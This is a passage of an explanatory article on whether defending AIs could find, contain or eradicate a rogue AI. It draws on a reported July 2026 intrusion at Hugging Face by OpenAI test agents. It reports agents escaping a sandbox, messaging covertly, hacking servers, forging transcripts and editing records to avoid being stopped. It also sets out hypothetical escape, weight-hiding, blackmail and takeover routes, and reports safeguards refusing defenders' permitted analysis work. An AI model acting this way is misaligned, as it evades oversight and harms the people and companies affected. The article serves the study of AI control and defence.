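# Using AI systems to fight a rogue AI

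## What a rogue AI is and where a second AI would come in

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence system that acts outside the control of its developers and users and works against attempts to stop it. No rogue AI has caused a catastrophe, but researchers study how people might respond to one because AI systems have become good at breaking into computers, and in 2026 some broke into real companies' systems during tests that went wrong. One proposed response is to send other AI systems, called defending AIs, to find, contain or destroy the rogue AI.

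Systems of this kind run on a model, which is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by using software to adjust the weights repeatedly until it does well at predicting text and at the tasks they reward. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps on its own to reach a goal, using software tools such as a web browser or a command line. When a chatbot proposes a command, a person decides whether to run it, but an agent runs the command itself, reads the result and moves on, so people have fewer chances to step in.

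Training sometimes produces a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend. Such a system need not hate people. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio imagines a military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computer infrastructure. It might work out that more data and experience would help, come to treat the enemy's people as obstacles, and act in ways that those who gave the order did not intend.

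The larger event that planners fear is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system with the skills to undermine control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The skills include long-term planning, deception, evading monitors and making copies of itself. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think that AI will never acquire the skills or that monitoring will catch the behaviour in time. The report concluded in February 2026, before the incidents of that summer, that systems showed early signs of these skills but not at the level loss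 of control would require.

A misaligned system may do nothing worse than cheat on a test, and a rogue AI on a single machine may be shut down within an hour. People can also lose control without any rogue AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a passive form of loss of control, in which people cede control to AI, and an active form, in which AI systems undermine it. A defending AI has an opponent only in the active form. Definitions of "rogue" also vary. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, applies the term to any system responsible for a loss-of-control event, whether or not it resists. The paper deals only with the extreme case, a rogue AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe.

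### Why switching off one computer may not be enough

If a rogue AI ran on one computer, people could switch that computer off, and some incidents may be that simple. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts hostile systems by how capable they are and how entrenched they are in infrastructure. A system low on both counts, a "nuisance rogue", may resist shutdown but poses no serious containment problem. A highly capable system that has only just escaped still depends on computers that people can identify, so there is a short time to cut it off before it becomes entrenched. Even agents of modest skill are hard to remove once they have copied themselves across cloud servers and personal devices. The worst case is a system that is both highly capable and entrenched.

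Because a model is a file, a copy works as well as the original. A rogue AI that obtained its own weights could send them to any suitable computer it could break into or rent, and the copies could work on different targets at the same time. Bengio adds that the copies could pool what each of them learned, much as developers already train one network across many machines. Nobody needs to steal the weights of an open-weight model, because they are already public, and the developer cannot recall them.

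Running a leading model takes specialised chips, which most personal devices lack. But a copy that is not running can still be dangerous. Gruetzemacher describes an agent that splits its weights into pieces and hides them on many consumer devices, along with a small program that follows the news. When people appear to be relaxing their emergency measures, the program reassembles the model and feeds it a prompt that the agent wrote before its defeat. The scenario is hypothetical, and Gruetzemacher concedes that it might take too much computation and that the revived system might be very slow. The agent would also need to gain access to a great many devices in advance, which takes long-term planning and considerable skill at hacking or persuasion.

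### The stages of a response

Gruetzemacher takes the routine that security teams follow for intruders and adapts it to AI. The stages, in order, are detection, verification, containment, eradication and recovery. A defending AI could help at each stage, though the skill and freedom it would need vary a good deal from one to the next.

Detection means noticing that something is wrong. Agents can generate more activity than people can read, and some loss-of-control events might unfold faster than people can make decisions. An obvious use of a second AI is therefore to read activity logs and raise an alarm. Such products are arriving. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) describes an open-source platform from the chip maker Nvidia, involving more than a hundred companies, that monitors agents and could quarantine them. A monitor has to read logs well, but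 it does not have to hack anything.

Verification means establishing that the alarm is real and whose system is behind it. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played a US National Security Council committee during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged as a key need because it would shape the international response. In a real attack in July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but did not yet know that the agents were OpenAI's, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* An AI can help reconstruct an attack from the traces it leaves, as one did for Hugging Face. But Gruetzemacher doubts that high confidence would come quickly, and the harshest countermeasures would hurt so many people that acting on a false alarm could itself be a disaster.

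Containment stops the rogue AI from spreading or acting, without necessarily destroying it. Most containment proposals rely more on disconnecting equipment than on AI, from isolating a single machine to cutting off networks and data centres and, at the extreme, shutting down power. A defending AI could do the fast, local work of quarantining machines and repairing the security flaws that the rogue AI would use next. Vermeer also considers "digital vermin", self-copying programs that would flood computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. They would have to modify themselves as the rogue AI fought back, and Vermeer is unsure whether they could keep up.

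Eradication means removing every working or dormant copy. Gruetzemacher treats it as a separate stage because lifting containment without it would bring back the original threat, and the rogue AI may have learned from its first failure. Proposals most often bring in a capable defending AI at this stage, partly because blunter tools can't finish the job. Vermeer examines several ways of shutting down the Internet and concludes that each would at best hinder or contain the rogue AI, and something else would have to eradicate it. That would require searching an enormous number of machines for software that hides, adapts and may fight back, which human teams could hardly do by hand. One proposed solution is a hunter/killer AI, a hypothetical system that would follow the rogue AI onto the machines it had reached and delete it there. Gruetzemacher thinks this idea suits eradication better than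 containment, because containment is urgent and a hunter would not immediately cut the rogue AI off from chips, power or networks.

People could avoid needing a second AI to hunt the rogue one by leaving the networks down permanently or replacing all the network and computing hardware. Gruetzemacher expects that replacement would give nearly complete confidence that the rogue AI was gone, but that hardly anyone would pay for it unless the damage had already come close to existential.

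Vermeer sketches a plan in which AI tools attack the rogue AI first and Internet restrictions follow, while Gruetzemacher would contain the rogue AI first. The order matters because AI tools that travel over networks cannot reach machines that containment has cut off, and, as Vermeer notes, people would then have to coordinate the eradication without the Internet.

Recovery brings systems back into service. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting them in a restricted "safe mode" until checks are complete, and a defending AI could do much of the checking. Recovery also requires removing the defending AI. Vermeer calls a built-in kill switch desirable but optional for digital vermin, partly because stopping the rogue AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards, and partly because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it to shut the vermin down.

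### The dilemma

A defending AI that only reads logs can be mediocre, but one that must beat an adaptive opponent across many machines has to be strong, or it may lose. The proposal's central difficulty is that a strong defending AI may be misaligned too, since its builders would probably rely on much the same methods that produced the rogue AI. An emergency would leave little time to check whether it was. Vermeer describes a version of this problem for hunter/killer AI, which would have to be capable enough to defeat the rogue AI while staying under human control. Those two requirements may be incompatible. Gruetzemacher expects that an effective hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target.

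Whether there is a way out depends on three questions. The first is how much capability defence needs. Vermeer points out that a defender could have whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find computing power on machines it had broken into, and that this advantage might make up for the restrictions that keep the defender under control.

The second system might share the first one's defects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents with the same underlying model or the same tools may fail in correlated ways, but notes that evidence from deployed systems is still limited. A defender from another developer might not have the same defect, though it could if the two developers trained their models in similar ways.

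People would also have to choose, test and release the defender in a hurry, and testing is hard even without a deadline. Models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests, according to the same review, and tests before release often fail to predict how a system behaves afterwards.

If a limited tool is enough to stop the rogue AI, a defect shared by both systems matters less, because a faulty tool with few powers can do only limited harm and should take less time to test. If the defender must be as capable as the rogue AI, success depends on whether the defender is sound and whether anyone can establish that in time.

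### Where things stand in December 2026

No rogue AI has caused a catastrophe, but AI agents have broken into real companies' systems. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face in July. About a week after OpenAI admitted this, PBS published *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Axios's *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

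That large number covers very different kinds of incident. An incident here is any case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, whether or not the steps succeeded. Some come from red-teaming, where a company deliberately tries to provoke bad behaviour, and most are not known to have caused real-world harm. Much of the total is due to the volume of testing, because companies put their models through hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and even a low rate of misbehaviour then produces thousands of cases. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its secure test environment in 1.5% of runs, in an experiment where escape was the only way to solve the task. Mills's sources expect the total to grow, though, and their list includes behaviours that detection and containment would have to handle, such as hijacking websites and trying to get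 past monitors.

People also dispute whether "rogue" is the right word. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the real issues. Anika Collier Navaroli, in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, compares the agents to a child who works out a hotel's Wi-Fi password, and cites an Associated Press warning to journalists that AI systems do not think, feel, want or understand. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that the word shifts blame away from companies such as OpenAI, since nothing appears to have restricted the agents from hacking outside servers.

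Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, takes the opposite view for practical reasons. During the Hugging Face attack, some agents planned while others carried out the plans, and a few argued or refused to cooperate. Goedecke argues that people who expected human-like behaviour could have predicted this, while people who see the agents as mere programs need a new theory to explain each behaviour. The argument doesn't require claiming that agents have an inner life, just as people can say that Amazon "wants" something without believing the company has feelings.

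The critics are right about most of the 2026 cases under the definition that opened this section, which requires resistance as well as escape. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) pointed out that the models in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were running with relaxed safeguards and broke into real systems while trying to finish their assigned tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The most serious sequence, which Moody quotes, comes closer to the definition. An agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to win a human maintainer's approval. When someone publicly challenged the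 submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. That was an attempt to avoid being stopped, even if the agent's goal was only to finish a test.

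## How Hugging Face used AI against escaped AI agents in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest case so far of people using AI against AI agents that had escaped their developer's control. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's internal systems, and the company's staff used language models to spot the attack and work out what the agents had done. There is much less evidence that AI helped to stop them.

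### The intrusion

The agents came from an OpenAI test of how well several of its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI reduced the agents' safeguards to see the most they could do. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. According to OpenAI's late-August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack.

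The agents could discuss tasks because they had found an unauthorised way to leave messages for each other. On July 8 some of them got out of the test environment and onto the internet. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

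The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday, July 11. In under 13 hours they went from one worker, a unit that processes users' datasets, to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. OpenAI found that by Monday they had run code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seem to be connected to the tests, according to a Hugging Face summary quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026).

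Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR's investigators found that many agents already had a way to produce the right flag but believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved these agents' results.

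In the transcripts, many agents joined the attack after noting that it was outside their task. One of them stopped because of this worry, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. This is evidence against Forlini's (2026) suggestion, in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, that the agents may not have considered the attack cheating.

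The agents behaved like skilled intruders, but their goal was a test score. A Hugging Face employee noted that the agents made destructive requests to the company's cloud systems only with a setting that simulates the result. A rogue AI trying to survive would have had reasons to hide copies of itself and attack the defenders' tools, so Hugging Face faced an easier opponent than the one planners worry about.

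### Detecting and reconstructing the attack

Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts and separate signs of real trouble from everyday noise. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), several of these signals together revealed the break-in. The disclosure was published on Thursday, July 16, and said the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so probably on Monday or soon after. The agents had been running commands on its servers since Saturday. Hugging Face then improved its alerting so that it pages a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend's warnings reached people slowly.

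The responders then had to find out what the agents had touched. They had a log of more than 17,000 actions, most of which had failed. They first sent the material to leading commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. So they switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines.

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze the whole log. The agents reconstructed the timeline, extracted the traces that would show whether a machine had been compromised, listed the credentials (passwords and access keys) that the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

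That comparison is the company's own estimate, and its disclosure does not describe how people checked the results. METR's investigators also had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They found that some of the attacking agents had learned to falsify their own transcripts to make one command look like another. About 7% of the transcripts they checked contained such forgeries, all on a small scale. Forged records can mislead a defending AI that works from its opponent's transcripts. Hugging Face had a partial safeguard because it could compare the agents' log with its own platform's records.

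Its reconstruction also depended on getting that log. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline from July 27, reports that the agents had used a computer outside both companies as a base, and that Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while fighting the intrusion. GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of the commands that the agents had encrypted.

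### Finding out whose agents they were

The analysis showed what the intruders had done but did not identify them. In its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face considered two possibilities, both wrong: a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or an open-weight model without any.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's internal network set off an investigation. On July 20, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, which showed that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

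OpenAI (2026) announced this on July 21. The statement credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. That is true of OpenAI's own network, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face had gone public. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company, and for several days nobody could have ruled out that it had.

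The admission prompted the review in which Anthropic found its three break-ins. OpenAI's own review showed that it had missed several chances to act. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts as early as May, though OpenAI has no evidence linking its agents' use of Hugging Face in late May to the July attack. Also in May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered these failures when OpenAI published its technical report on August 26.

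OpenAI also had AI monitors, but it was not using them on the tests in question. They read the reasoning that its agents write down before they act, and flag dangerous plans. When OpenAI later ran its current monitors on the records, it concluded that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This probably overstates how well the monitors would have worked at the time, because OpenAI had since improved them using what it learned from the incident. Still, a monitor of this kind only has to read and raise an alarm, and people could then have stopped the test.

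### Who stopped the attack

Some headlines gave GLM-5.2 the credit, including Shen's *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). But the AsiaOne article, a Reuters story, describes Hugging Face using the model to analyse data from the hack.

The published accounts firmly support only the claim that Hugging Face used AI for detection and analysis. The company also closed the security holes, removed the intruders from its servers, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Its disclosure lists these measures separately from the AI analysis, doesn't credit AI with any of them, and thanks the teams who responded around the clock. The best evidence that AI did more is OpenAI's July 21 statement, which says that Hugging Face's "security team and agents" detected and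 stopped the activity. But OpenAI was describing another company's response and didn't say what part the agents had played. The responders may well have used AI tools while making the repairs.

Hugging Face's defence may not be the whole reason the attack ended. METR's investigators found that a large share of the agents' test runs stopped early on July 12, for reasons they could not establish, and the attack wound down after that. Hugging Face's record of the intruders' actions ends on the afternoon of July 13.

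The repairs kept the agents out of Hugging Face, but the models were running on OpenAI's computers, where Hugging Face couldn't stop them. Agents kept attacking OpenAI's internal network until July 19. OpenAI then stopped the tests, and by July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved and locked away their weights. On July 29 it shut down one more version, which had taken ten days from the first alert to find, even though OpenAI was searching its own computers for its own models. Nobody in this incident had to eradicate a rogue AI that had copied itself to strangers' machines, which would be much harder.

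### Why commercial models refused to help

Responders who use a model to investigate an attack have to show it real attack commands and malicious code. An attacker seeking help could submit the same material, and Hugging Face concluded that the providers' safeguards could not distinguish responders from attackers. It did not name the models at first, but its later report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", as Forlini recounts.

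The safeguards have a purpose, since hackers in earlier attacks had persuaded models to help by claiming to do legitimate defence work. But in July the attacking agents ran with reduced safeguards while the defenders faced the full set. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage when attackers still have capable models. Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue called for all defenders to have more powerful models without restrictions, though the company's disclosure says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, wanted providers to keep the safeguards but vary them according to who is asking.

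AI providers have moved towards giving defenders more access. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for security teams on July 21, after the attack was over. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* does not mention Hugging Face, but by October it offered defenders a level of access that covers incident response and malware analysis. Applicants must verify their identity and confirm that they have certain security measures, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The agents were in Hugging Face's servers for about two days, so a company that applied after discovering a similar attack could get its answer too late. Anthropic also warns that its safeguards may still block some permitted work.

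Approval would also not have kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company, since Anthropic's programme requires most participants to let Anthropic retain their data. Hugging Face kept the credentials in-house by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

Hugging Face therefore advises defenders to have a capable model that they can run themselves, "vetted and ready before an incident". It had not done this itself, and turned to GLM-5.2 only after the commercial models had failed. It could switch quickly partly because it had the computing power and a staff who work with open-weight models every day, and few companies have both. The hurried choice carried little risk because the model only had to read logs on machines that Hugging Face controlled. If the company had needed an AI to pursue the intruders on its live servers, a poor choice could have caused more damage.

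## The case that only a comparably capable AI can defeat a rogue one

People who argue that only a comparably capable AI can defeat a rogue one have in mind an opponent that fights back. This would be harder to defeat than the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were not trying to outlast its defenders. Proponents call an AI comparably capable if its ability is close to the rogue AI's in the skills that decide the conflict, such as hacking, planning and speed. They think a weaker defender would lose, and that an equal one would probably win because people would have far more computers to run it on.

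### Why a weaker defender might lose

An agent can read the result of one command and send the next within seconds. A person who has to approve each command must notice the request, understand it and decide. Suppose removing an intruder takes a hundred steps, each depending on the result of the last. An agent that needs one minute per step finishes in an hour and forty minutes. If a person also takes ten minutes to approve each step, the job takes more than eighteen hours, which is longer than OpenAI's agents took to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face. Extra computers would not speed up the approved job, because the steps have to happen in order and each one waits for a person.

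A rogue AI could also run many copies of itself. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, estimates that once a developer had trained a system able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer, the same computers could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, equal to about 5–10% of the world's working-age population. This is because training the system would take far more computing power than running it. An escaped AI would have far fewer computers than the company that trained it, but it would also need far fewer copies to overwhelm a security team; about 700 agents joined the July attack.

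The copies could also adapt. When defenders closed one route, each copy could look for another and share what it found with the rest. An unnamed AI executive quoted by Bomey and Sabin compares the problem to stopping a teenager from sneaking out at night. A parent can forbid using the doors, the garage and the windows, but would not think to forbid building a bulldozer and driving it through the wall. Rules written in advance cover only what their writers imagined, so the defender has to recognise new moves and work out replies during the attack.

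The defenders also have to protect every machine, account and employee, while the rogue AI needs only one they missed. They have to find the gaps before it does, and an AI that can do this reliably is probably about as good at hacking as the rogue AI.

The need for speed is an argument for automated defenses, but not necessarily for highly capable ones, because a simple program can be fast. Speed rules out human approval of every step, but people can keep control by approving a whole class of actions in advance, as banks do when they let software block suspicious card payments. Adaptation is a better argument for comparable capability, because a simple program can't invent an answer to a trick that nobody foresaw. How much this matters depends on how often a rogue AI would need new tricks. If it mostly used known security flaws, defenders could do a lot by fixing them.

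### The strategy-stealing assumption

Even if a weaker defender would lose to a rogue AI, an equally capable one might lose too. The best-known reason to think it would not comes from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019).

The name comes from game theory. In some games, such as Hex, an extra piece on the board never hurts the player who owns it, so the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If they did, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy as though they had gone second. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

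Christiano applies a similar idea to AI. If unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%, people might hope to end up with at least 99% of the influence over the future. Christiano credits the argument for this to the researcher Jessica Taylor. If the people are divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and the same ability to gain influence, there are 100 equal players competing for a fixed total. Each can then expect 1/100 of the total, and the 99 human groups together can expect 99/100.

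The strategy-stealing assumption holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use, a human group of similar size has a matching strategy that would win it a similar amount of influence. Christiano means flexible influence, which people can decide later how to use. The assumption is most plausible for gathering resources. If an unaligned AI makes money by trading shares, an aligned AI, meaning one that pursues what its users intend, can make the same trades for its users. Without such an AI, people could not match the trades of a much more capable system, so the argument requires aligned AI of about equal ability.

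An expected share of 99% for people still leaves a 1% chance that the AI takes everything, if the contest is winner-takes-all and each of the 100 players has an equal chance. Few governments would accept that risk. But the argument treats the 99 human groups as rivals, and in a real emergency many of them would work together against the rogue AI, which should improve their odds.

### Which exceptions matter in a fight

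Christiano admits that there is no clean argument for the assumption and treats it as a plausible default, then lists eleven ways it could fail. Some of these would matter only over a long time and would not decide a conflict that lasted days or months. For example, people's values may drift over generations, or people may care less than an AI does about the distant future and so invest less in shaping it.

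The first exception on the list, that aligning AI may be difficult, would be enough on its own to stop people from copying the rogue AI's strategy. If they can build capable AI but can't align it, they have no AI they can rely on to carry out that strategy for them.

Human fragility would matter almost as much. A rogue AI could threaten to release a dangerous pathogen, and its opponents could not make the same threat because software doesn't get ill. Christiano is fairly optimistic about this because he thinks aligned AI could, in the worst case, keep people in some protected or dormant state until the conflict was over. That would preserve people's share of long-run influence, which is the subject of his post, but anyone planning for an emergency would regard it as a catastrophe.

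Christiano also worries about persuasion. A defending AI under human control takes orders from people, and a rogue AI could deceive, bribe or blackmail those people. For instance, it could convince an official that the defending AI was the real threat. The defenders can't fully copy this strategy because the rogue AI has no human superiors to target.

Other exceptions concern bargaining and recklessness. An opponent that doesn't care whether cities have electricity can credibly threaten to destroy the power grid. People, and a defender that shared their values, would be more reluctant to run such risks. A rogue AI with something to protect, such as the data centres it runs on, might be more careful.

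The rogue AI would have a further advantage because it could ignore the law. A company's defending AI could not lawfully break into strangers' computers to delete copies of the rogue AI. Governments could authorise such break-ins, but only on their own territory, and the copies would spread to other countries.

A defender that lets people correct it will also carry out some of their mistakes. Accepting correction makes it safer, but less able to copy a clever strategy that its supervisors don't understand. These disadvantages remain even if it is as capable as the rogue AI, so the defenders would need another advantage to offset them.

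### How far more computers would go

The most obvious advantage is the one in computing power that Vermeer points out. The example below estimates how large it might be and shows what would cancel it out.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch's July 2026 figures, reported in Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, cover more than 60 very large AI data centres, some still under construction. Together they account for about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of about 44 million.

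Suppose the rogue AI gets 1% of this, or 440,000 H100-equivalents. That is generous to the rogue AI, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million in total at the end of 2025. Suppose the defenders devote 10% to the fight, or 4.4 million. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so the defenders would need about a seventh of those companies' chips. Suppose also that each side's useful work grows in proportion to its computing power.

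The defenders would then have ten times as much computing power as the rogue AI. They would lose this advantage if the rogue AI got ten times as much useful work out of each chip. In general, the break-even gap in efficiency is the defenders' computing power divided by the rogue AI's. The table gives this gap for other assumptions. A figure below 1 means the rogue AI starts with more computing power than the defenders.

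| Rogue AI's share of world AI computing power | Defenders use 1% | Defenders use 10% | Defenders use 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (44,000 H100-equivalents) | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| 1% (440,000) | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 5% (2.2 million) | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |

A rogue AI might be more efficient because it is a newer and better model than the defenders'. Epoch AI has estimated that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. If defenders could make up for an older model by increasing their computing power by the same factor, ten times the computing power would cover a lag of about four months at the fastest rate and about a year at the slowest.

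Defenders who had to rely on open-weight models would be in that range. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in October 2026, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. At the same exchange rates, a defender that far behind would need roughly 3 to 40 times the rogue AI's computing power to match it, so a tenfold advantage might or might not be enough.

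This conversion is rough and may overstate the strength of either side. Costs fall partly because chips get cheaper and sellers compete, so the figures probably overstate how much more efficient the models become. That would make a lag easier to make up for than the calculation suggests. But an older model may be unable to do some tasks, such as understanding how a new attack works, however many copies are running. The calculation is most useful for work that divides easily, such as checking many machines for known signs of intrusion, and least useful for anticipating an opponent's next plan.

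The defenders' job may also be larger. If they have to check five machines for every one that the rogue AI uses, their tenfold advantage shrinks to twofold, and a rogue AI that was twice as efficient would match them. Waiting for human approval also slows the defenders, and more chips can't remove that delay.

H100-equivalents are also an imperfect measure. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, they compare chips by theoretical operations per second, which differs from real performance. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power on Epoch's usual measure grew only 2.6-fold. The standard measure therefore understates how well newer chips run agents. That difference may favour defenders, who could choose the newest chips, while a rogue AI would have to use whatever it could obtain.

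Time might also help the defenders. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and the rogue AI stays at 440,000 H100-equivalents, its share falls from 1% to about 0.4% in a year. But the rogue AI might be able to get more. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky describes how AIs could earn money, for example by trading, and recruit people to rent servers for them. A rented server would be harder to find than a hacked one because it looks like any other customer's. Karnofsky also thinks a world with few AIs could in many ways be more dangerous, because a rogue AI would face little competition for computers. On that view, defending AIs help just by using chips that the rogue AI could otherwise use.

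However, the defenders' chips are already in use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that a shortage of computing power is probably near if current trends continue, especially for the long tasks that agents do. Taking a tenth of the world's AI chips at short notice would cut off paying customers, possibly including hospitals or security teams. Governments could order this, but the rogue AI would keep operating while the defenders waited for the order.

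### Who holds the view now

The break-ins of 2026 made a version of this view common in the technology industry. Bomey and Sabin reported in September that executives, researchers and security professionals saw more AI as the surest solution to the growing AI security crisis. They wanted AI to help write the rules that restrict agents, to investigate and stop rogue agents, and to secure the systems that agents attack. Microsoft, Cisco, Google and CrowdStrike had all introduced AI models for security work. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he hoped that controlling AI is an engineering problem: "If it's not an engineering problem, it's not solvable."

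Most of these people claim only that human teams can't keep up without AI, and Hugging Face's experience supports them. That doesn't mean the defending AI has to be as capable as the attacker. Some of the view's supporters also have a financial interest in it. Nvidia sells the chips that defending AIs would run on, and Brad Gastwirth, a market analyst whom Bomey and Sabin quote, notes that running security agents alongside working agents creates new demand for computing power. This interest doesn't make the supporters wrong, but it makes their confidence weaker evidence. Bomey and Sabin add that some security teams are already overwhelmed by the choice of products, and that people still have to set the priorities.

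Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, more broadly compares good AI systems to a police force that would take down badly behaved ones. This is closer to Christiano's argument, since a police force must at least match the criminals it faces and relies on having most of society's resources behind it. But LeCun presents it as a reason not to worry much about rogue AI, while Christiano gives eleven ways it could fail.

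### Whether an aligned equal would exist

These arguments assume that people already have an aligned AI about as capable as the rogue one. Critics object that building such a system is the hard part. If developers knew how, they would have used the same methods on the first system, and it would probably not have gone rogue. This objection is only partly fair to Christiano, because his strategy-stealing argument is conditional. It describes what people could do if alignment worked, and he lists the failure of alignment as the first exception. The objection is much stronger against anyone who offers good AIs as a reason for confidence.

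The best reply is that models may misbehave only occasionally. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in only a small share of its test runs, and some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. A rogue AI might therefore be one run that went wrong while thousands of copies of the same model kept working normally. Those copies would be as capable as the rogue one, and people would already have them. If one developer's best model went rogue, a competitor's might also be only a few months behind, and the example above suggests that a large advantage in computing power could sometimes make up for that gap.

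This reply works only if the copies keep behaving well when people send them into the fight. Opus's record comes from one experiment, and fighting a rogue AI would be a very different task, with broad powers, urgent instructions and an opponent trying to win the defender over. A model that behaves well in ordinary work might behave badly under those conditions. The risk is greatest for a hunter/killer AI, because of the freedom it would need.

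Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay raises a related problem with relying on a balance of power among AIs. The balance works if the AIs oppose one another, as rival countries do. If they instead share goals that differ from people's and are willing to coordinate, the outcome depends on how the AIs' combined numbers and resources compare with people's, and some of the AIs that people had turned to for help would be on the other side. In the example above, the defenders gave 10% of the world's AI computing power to an AI fighting a rogue AI that held 1%. If the defending AI changed sides, the rogue AI's side would have 11%.

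## The case that a second powerful AI would repeat the first failure

If only a comparably capable AI could beat a rogue one, people would need a second system that had the abilities that made the first one dangerous but stayed on their side. Critics doubt that people could get such a system. Their objections apply most strongly to the hunter/killer AI, which needs both great skill and great freedom to do its job.

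### Control against effectiveness

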